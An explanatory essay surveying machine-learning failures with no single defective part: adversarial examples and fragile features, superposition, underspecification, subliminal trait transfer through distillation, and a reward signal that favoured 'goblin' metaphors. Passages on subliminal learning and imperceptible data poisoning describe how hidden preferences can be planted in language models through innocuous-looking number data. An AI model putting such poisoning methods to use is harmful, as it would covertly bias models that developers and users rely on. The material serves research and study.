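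A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

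The linear classifier shows how a feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs shifts by 0.01 in the direction of its weight for a bird and by 0.01 in the opposite direction for a dog, with added random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A guess based on one input would be right 50.8 percent of the time. But the total score averages 1 for birds and −1 for dogs, also with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the classifier is right 97.7 percent of the time. If the noise is independent across inputs and normally distributed, no classifier could do better.

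An attacker who moves each input by 0.02 shifts the average score for birds from 1 to −1, and the feature's agreement with the label, after rescaling, falls from 0.89 to −0.89. Accuracy drops to 2.3 percent, even though the data are accurate and the weights are the best possible for ordinary inputs.

To discourage models from using such features, developers can change what training minimises. Adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of each example and lowers the loss on that:

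$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta; x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The formula for adversarial training resembles group DRO, with the worst perturbation in place of the worst group. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because the model no longer uses features that help on ordinary inputs. Ilyas and colleagues say this loss isn't inevitable, and describe data for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training does not find that classifier.

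The argument also explains why attacks often transfer, meaning that a picture designed to fool one model also fools another. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The answer depends on whether real datasets contain useful but fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to look for such features in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

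One experiment tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. The researchers first trained a robust network with adversarial training. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and gradually altered it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label. In the new training set, only the features that the robust network used should still predict the label. As a control, they built another set in the same way using an ordinary network, then trained new networks on each set by the standard method.

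The table gives accuracy on the original test pictures, without an attack and with attacks of two sizes. Attack size is measured with $p = 2$, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a picture would move each colour value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack (%) | Size 0.25 (%) | Size 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
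| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt using a robust network | Standard | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt using an ordinary network | Standard | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the data made a standard network much harder to attack, so how vulnerable a network is after standard training depends on the data. But the new network was far less robust than the one used to build its training set, and building that set required changing the training method first.

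The other experiment tried to keep only the fragile features:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Choose a wrong target label for each training picture. In one version the target is random (so it is occasionally right by chance), and in the other it is always the next class in a fixed list.
3. Alter the picture very slightly so that the network gives the target label.
4. Replace the correct label with the target.
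5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. For example, a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "cat". The researchers also ran the experiment on larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs and insects.

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | ImageNet groups test accuracy (%) |
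|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The new network was trained on almost no pictures with labels that a person would accept, yet it classified many ordinary pictures correctly. Whatever the attack added to the dog picture to make the first network classify it as a cat must also be present in real photographs of cats.

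The version with the fixed list is the stricter test. If every altered dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise the visible dogs will call real dogs "cat". When the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way, so that this mistake counted as correct, the CIFAR-10 network matched only 16.2 percent of them. They then repeated the construction with a robust network in step 1. The new network matched 65.5 percent of the shifted labels and 5.8 percent of the correct ones, so it had learned mostly from what people can see. The useful signal in the original experiment evidently came from fragile features that only the ordinary network used.

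### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on this work, several of them with new experiments.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack towards a random label might add a faint version of a robust feature, such as a little blue for "plane". To measure this, he trained a simple classifier using only ten features that he could prove were robust. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 23.5 percent after training on the random-target set, but 6.8 percent after training on the fixed-list set. Leakage of robust features therefore explains part of the 63.3 percent accuracy obtained with the random-target set, but not the 43.7 percent obtained with the fixed-list set.

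Goh also found a gap in the definitions. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), he mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The definitions count the mixture as useful and fragile, even though its useful part is robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-list result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to link the useful part with the wrong label.

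*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed pictures with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1 percent of test pictures correctly, and used it to relabel the training set. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had labelled wrongly, and it reached 49.7 percent accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91 percent of real digits.

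Wallace concluded that the labels pass on information about the network that assigned them. A network that has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that mistake. Engstrom and colleagues agree but see this as support for their view, since the new network could do well on real pictures only if the features it picked up were useful there. Their reply is convincing about usefulness, but it doesn't establish that all these features are fragile, and a green background, for example, presumably isn't.

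The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that appear to carry no useful feature. He trained one network to attack and ten others of the same type. The attack then looked for a small change that made the first network give the target label while the other ten still gave the correct one. In symbols, it minimised

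$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten. A change that added a real feature of cats would tend to affect all the networks, so this attack avoids such changes.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-list experiment. The table gives his results when no colour value could move by more than 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the original network (%) | Fools a new network (%) | Accuracy after training, correct labels (%) | Accuracy after training, shifted labels (%) |
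|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The attack almost always fooled the network it targeted but rarely fooled a freshly trained one. A network trained on the altered pictures learned to match the animals shown to their shifted labels, and learned almost nothing that helped it predict the correct labels. These adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

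Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no fragile direction. The task was to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a little noise in each pixel and 10 percent of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then made it misclassify almost every test picture, although the same network had been robust after a single pass over the data. Random label errors at this rate don't change the best classifier, but the network's decision boundary had bent to fit each error. Data corruption and overfitting together caused the vulnerability.

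Nakkiran noted that the fixed-list result also describes a way to poison data. An attacker could alter every training picture imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct, so someone checking the training set by eye would find nothing wrong. The trained network would then give each ordinary test picture a particular wrong label 43.7 percent of the time.

In response, Engstrom and colleagues maintain that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not eliminate adversarial examples while models also use fragile features. They say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs, or that such examples come purely from the dataset. This position is narrower than the paper's title, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict it. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that his examples don't transfer between models and that a new network learns nothing useful from them, which fits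 their view that attacks transfer because models share features.

### Data, computation and geometry

Ilyas and colleagues compare their explanation with several earlier ones, including the proposal by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classifiers need more data. In the theoretical model of Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn a good ordinary classifier for inputs with $d$ dimensions, but the number needed for a robust one grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that cannot use fragile features can learn less from each example.

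Another proposal is that a robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a learning problem with this property. To make an accurate but vulnerable classifier easy to find, they added a faint signal that encoded the correct label. That signal is a useful but fragile feature of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe, and the construction depends on it.

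Geometric accounts explain adversarial examples by the position of the boundary between the regions where a classifier gives different answers. Tanay and Griffin suggested that real pictures occupy a thin slice of the space of possible pictures, and that the boundary can tilt so close to this slice that a small step out of the slice crosses it. They attributed the tilt to overfitting, which fits Nakkiran's black and white pictures but can't explain why a network learns to recognise real cats from perturbations alone. Other researchers proved that for certain distributions with many dimensions, any boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier could be robust. Adversarial training produces fairly robust networks on standard datasets, so this result can't fully explain adversarial examples in those datasets.

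Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, using the same arithmetic as the example with 10,000 inputs. Attacks that assume linearity often work. But networks that behave less linearly have not proved more robust, and linearity alone doesn't determine which directions a network will be sensitive to.

### More features than dimensions

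A more recent explanation concerns how the model represents features internally. At each layer, a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than 20 features in it if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

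Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. For example, three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so activating one feature by 1 changes the apparent strength of each of the others by −0.5. This does little harm on most ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, because the network can learn to filter out weak signals. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their small effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the apparent strength of "cat" by 0.5.

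Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when each feature was rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when they stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

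They then studied ResNet-18, an image classifier in which nobody knows the true features. They used sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a network's internal numbers into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed robust networks more accurately than ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

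*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that other, untested differences between the networks might explain the autoencoder result. It also describes 2025 work by Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features in another way. They found that as adversarial training made networks more robust, the number of features rose on simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, but fell when tasks were harder or capacity was more limited.

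Stevinson and colleagues traced a longer chain of causes, from correlations in the data to attacks that transfer. They used an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the label after any change instead of assuming that a small change preserves it. A linear network had to pass this evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there were classes, which forced the classes to overlap.

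For such a network, the best way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is a change in the direction

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights leading into the bottleneck, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. An input for a third class changes too, in proportion to how far that class's direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

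The researchers then varied the correlations between inputs. Networks tend to place features that often occur together where they interfere less, so strong correlations leave few possible arrangements. An attack on one network worked on another more often when their arrangements were more alike.

| Correlations in the training data | Arrangement of the classes | Attacks that transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
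| None | Differs between networks | 5 |
| Inputs linked in pairs | Partly the same | 33 |
| All inputs linked in a cycle | Nearly identical | 98 |

When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the classes no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attacks failed. In this task, superposition is enough to make the model vulnerable, and removing it eliminates the vulnerability.

The evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack is weaker for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues added bottlenecks to vision transformers and compared each attack with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that robustness to attack was low and roughly the same across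 these bottlenecks. Networks with little measured interference were therefore still easy to attack, so something else must have contributed, perhaps superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account to the one based on fragile features. He used the same small networks as Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones representing fragile features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, standard training dropped none. On Elimadi's account, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store.

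The link is plausible, but the experiment made it easy to find. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the permitted attack depended on the whole input. At the highest sparsity tested, the attack could move an input by about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore swamp the weak features, so there was little benefit in keeping them. The experiment also differs from the setting of Ilyas and colleagues, who call a feature useful if it predicts a label. This network only had to reconstruct its inputs, so none of its features predicted a label.

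### What each account implies about the fault

Each explanation suggests a different repair, and the repair indicates where the fault would be.

| Explanation | What would reduce the vulnerability | Where the fault would be |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile but useful features | Removing them from the data, or discouraging their use in training | What training asks for |
| Too little data | More examples | The training set |
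| Limits of computation | Nothing practical | Nowhere an engineer could repair |
| Geometry that affects every classifier | Nothing | Nowhere, because the task is at its limit |
| Overfitting | Stopping training earlier, or correcting labels | The training method, the labels or both |
| Superposition | More dimensions, or fewer features | The design of the model |

In the fragile-features account, the data are accurate, so calling them defective would be misleading. The developers also got what they trained for, a model that predicts labels on ordinary pictures. But they also wanted $f(x + \delta) = f(x)$ for every small $\delta$, which is a partial specification, like Kästner's rule that cropping a scan slightly should not change the diagnosis. If developers need the model to meet this specification but train only for accuracy, the training design is at fault, and none of the four categories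 covers that fault well.

Of the four categories, spurious correlation is the closest match for adversarial examples. A fragile feature meets the standard of generalisability on new test pictures, as the fixed-list experiment shows, but not that of human-likeness, because people can't see it. Using it is shortcut learning only if we count attacks among the conditions the model should handle.

The Distill exchange is often summarised as showing that adversarial examples are both bugs and features. This answers the question if it means that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others exploit the quirks of one network, because researchers can test a set of examples by training a new network on them. Checking whether the examples transfer to other networks is less reliable. In the artificial task without correlations, every input was real evidence for its class, yet only 5 percent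 of attacks transferred because each network had arranged the classes differently.

"Both" can also mean that a single failure requires a fragile feature in the data and a training method that uses it. This is probably true of many standard attacks. Standard training on rebuilt data improved robustness, and so did adversarial training on the original data. But this classification is incomplete because it doesn't help an engineer choose between the two repairs. In practice the choice is fairly clear, since adversarial training worked better and was needed to rebuild the data.

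### How robust classifiers are now

Adversarial training has improved robustness but has not solved the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four high-performing robust classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 4/255.

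| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Even the best of these models misclassifies more than a third of the images under attack. They are specialised image classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to large multimodal models. The public results are also getting old. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the RobustBench leaderboard lists 98 robust models for the most common CIFAR-10 test, and the newest dates from 2024.

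Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust classifiers sort pictures as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the four classifiers confidently chose different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people took part, and ten of them chose between the two labels for each picture. Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice among the other participants matched them at least 85 percent of the time.

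The four classifiers had to average 50 percent, because whenever two classifiers disagree and a person picks one of their labels, exactly one of them matches. Their individual scores are more informative, and none was noticeably better than the rest. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. A model can therefore resist many small perturbations and still separate two classes differently from most people.

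## Failures that arise between working parts

An adversarial example can cause a model to fail even when its training data are accurate and its weights are exactly what training produced. More ordinary failures can also occur without an obviously defective part. If an inspector checked the training data, weights, code and inputs separately, each against the rules for its kind, every part would pass in some cases. In other cases, which part the inspector rejected would depend on when the inspection took place.

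### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate

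$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ measures how fast infected people infect others and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, the rate is 0.2 per day. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, it is also 0.2, so both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, about 30 percent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 percent in the second. The forecast that training returns depends on the values from which it happened to start.

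To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained model, 30 times with different seeds and ways of setting the initial values. They then ran stress tests on all the networks to check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. Some tests used the ordinary test pictures with added damage, such as blur. Another, ObjectNet, uses photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

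| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary pictures had no clear correlation with scores on damaged ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary scores to pick the network that handled damage best. Networks with similar average scores also disagreed about individual pictures. For the 113 classes that ObjectNet covers, two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 24.5 percent of the ordinary pictures and 50.9 percent of the ObjectNet ones.

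D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models closer to practical use. Ten eye-disease classifiers that differed only in their random initial values at the start of fine-tuning varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

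Domain shift can't explain why some networks did better than others, because all 50 faced the same shift. It is still the existing category with the best argument for it, since the networks differ so much only when the pictures change. That argument is fairly strong for the pixelated pictures, because pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, while changing the seed typically moved it by two or three.

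Spurious correlation fits less well. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where a misleading feature improves predictions on the training distribution. For example, doctors may draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous. Using the ink improves a classifier's accuracy on such pictures, so identically trained classifiers should share the defect. In an underspecified procedure, some of the best-scoring models may also behave well in use, but neither the loss nor the test set selects for them. An inspector would have to reject the list of requirements, because the developers wanted a model that could cope with blur and new cameras but never trained or tested for it.

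### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is called distillation. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from outputs that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. In a replication with openly available models, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used the following procedure:

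1. Give a language model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages. The prompt tells the model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. Ask this teacher to continue lists of numbers, and collect 30,000 replies.
3. Remove replies that contain anything except properly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on these replies, without the system prompt about the animal.
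5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that never had the prompt.

The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the original work. Preferences for politicians passed from teacher to student even more strongly. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its replies, while the student of a teacher told to love Trump named him in about 78 percent. But some Qwen students named the teacher's animal less often than the control did, and the effect was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral-8B.

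An inspector would have little reason to reject the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from the control lists, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Why a shared starting point matters

This can happen even in a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Suppose its preference for owls is $a$ and its output on number tasks is $a + b$. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to match that output. The two weights affect the sum equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls from the number task alone.

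Suppose instead that the student starts with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$. Its number output is 3, so training lowers each weight by 1 to bring the sum down to 1. Its preference for owls falls to −1, so the same training data have moved this student away from the teacher's preference.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a related one for networks with a separate set of unrelated outputs. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ record how much each output on the unrelated task responds to each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from those of the starting model by about $J\Delta$. With squared error as the loss, one training step of size $\eta$ moves a student from the same starting point by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement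 and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student's step can't take it in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. If the teacher changed through a single training step, this also means the student's step can't worsen the student's performance on the teacher's task, apart from effects too small for the approximation to capture. If the two models start from different points, the difference between their outputs isn't $J\Delta$, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

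Real training takes many steps, which the proof does not cover. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied this case using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. Although its training included no digits, the student classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

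At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with the direction that would most improve its digit classification. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed the positive overlap, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small but persistent overlap therefore caused nearly all of the transfer.

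The effect can also spread an ordinary data fault. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a teacher on pictures of digits and clothing, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from a clean version of the model and learned only from the teacher's outputs on digits. In a small, simple network, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41 percent as often as the teacher, but almost none of the confusion passed on in convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Checking only the student's digit data would have revealed nothing about clothing.

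### How much depends on the pair

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which similarities between teacher and student matter, using variants of the small language model Pythia-160M. Some variants had the same initial random weights, some saw their training data in the same order, and some shared neither. In the table, a student counts as a success if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median rise includes only these successes.

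| What teacher and student share | Successful students (%) | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

All four success rates were above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one makes it much stronger. The difference between the top two rows also fits the theory, which requires teacher and student to match when the student begins learning from the teacher. Models with the same initial weights no longer match by then if they have seen their data in different orders.

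Identical teacher-student pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it generated. Those probabilities include those for animal names, and removing the names from a version of this training greatly reduced the transfer.

Whether a skill passes from a teacher model to a student may also depend on which models are paired. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student built on the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control.

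*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why identical models transfer traits so well. The researchers found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated its data, nearly all of the trait transfer disappeared. The vector that makes a model favor owls also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that can be specific to that model, so a different model can't easily recover the vector from those numbers.

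Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give further evidence that meaningless quirks carry much of the signal. They added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student before generating data. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful links between animals and numbers.

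Even with the right teacher and student, the trait may appear only under the right prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals, but with Qwen's usual prompt and the same weights, it did so in only 0.9 percent. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues later showed that LoRA is not essential by producing the effect in Pythia-160M while training all the weights.

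### Are the numbers corrupt?

Of the existing categories, data corruption has the strongest case. A biased model wrote the numbers, and students trained on the control numbers do not acquire the bias. A developer could forbid training on the outputs of models with unwanted traits, and an inspector could apply that rule much like the rule against leakage. Nief and colleagues also warn that an attacker might use subliminal learning to poison data.

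In some models, the bias is also measurable in the numbers. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then replaced all the numbers in ordinary replies with numbers drawn at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models.

Data can also bias a model without coming from a biased teacher. In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, generated lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's answer about its favourite animal, then changed that answer by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different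 seeds and data orders. Underspecification therefore affects which data can bias a model as well as how the model performs on stress tests.

The label "bird" on a photograph of a spaniel is wrong whatever model trains on it, but a list of numbers that makes one model's outputs favor elephants may have no effect on another model. We can call the list corrupted only in relation to a particular model, so someone inspecting the data without that model could not decide whether to reject it.

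### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a good example of a fault that moves from one part to another. OpenAI's models had begun to use more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. A single goblin in an answer is harmless, so someone checking individual answers would have had little reason to report a bug.

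The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting with a system prompt instructing the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

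The prompt did not mention goblins, so it could explain only part of the habit. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

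OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Creature words became more common in answers with the prompt, but their frequency also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The same weights produce both sets of answers, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

The habit then entered the training data. OpenAI had reused some of its models' answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, as well as too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

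OpenAI has good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but how much the reused answers added is less clear. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so both the reward and the reused answers may have affected it. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with only one or the other.

Spurious correlation is the most plausible existing category. Creature words often appear in playful writing, and the reward apparently relied on them as a sign of playfulness, which developers would not want. The category fits the start of the problem well, with the reward in place of the labels. It fits the later stages less well, because removing the reward does not remove goblins from answers the model has already written. An inspector who saw only the examples for GPT-5.5 might reject them as corrupted data, although each one could be a good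 answer.

OpenAI responded by retiring the Nerdy personality, removing the part of the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtering creature words out of training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, it also added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction changed the model's behaviour but left the underlying tendency in the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and restore the goblin mentions.

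### Three changes to Claude Code

Instructions and settings around a model can also cause failures. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the product were responsible, and the servers running the models were unaffected. As with Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, the problems affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

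| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a long pause | 26 March | 10 April |
| System prompt asking for shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic changed the default deliberately. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning generally improves the answer but takes more time. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but was much faster on most tasks. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic called its decision the wrong tradeoff. But the software had worked as the engineers intended, so an inspector would have found no defective part.

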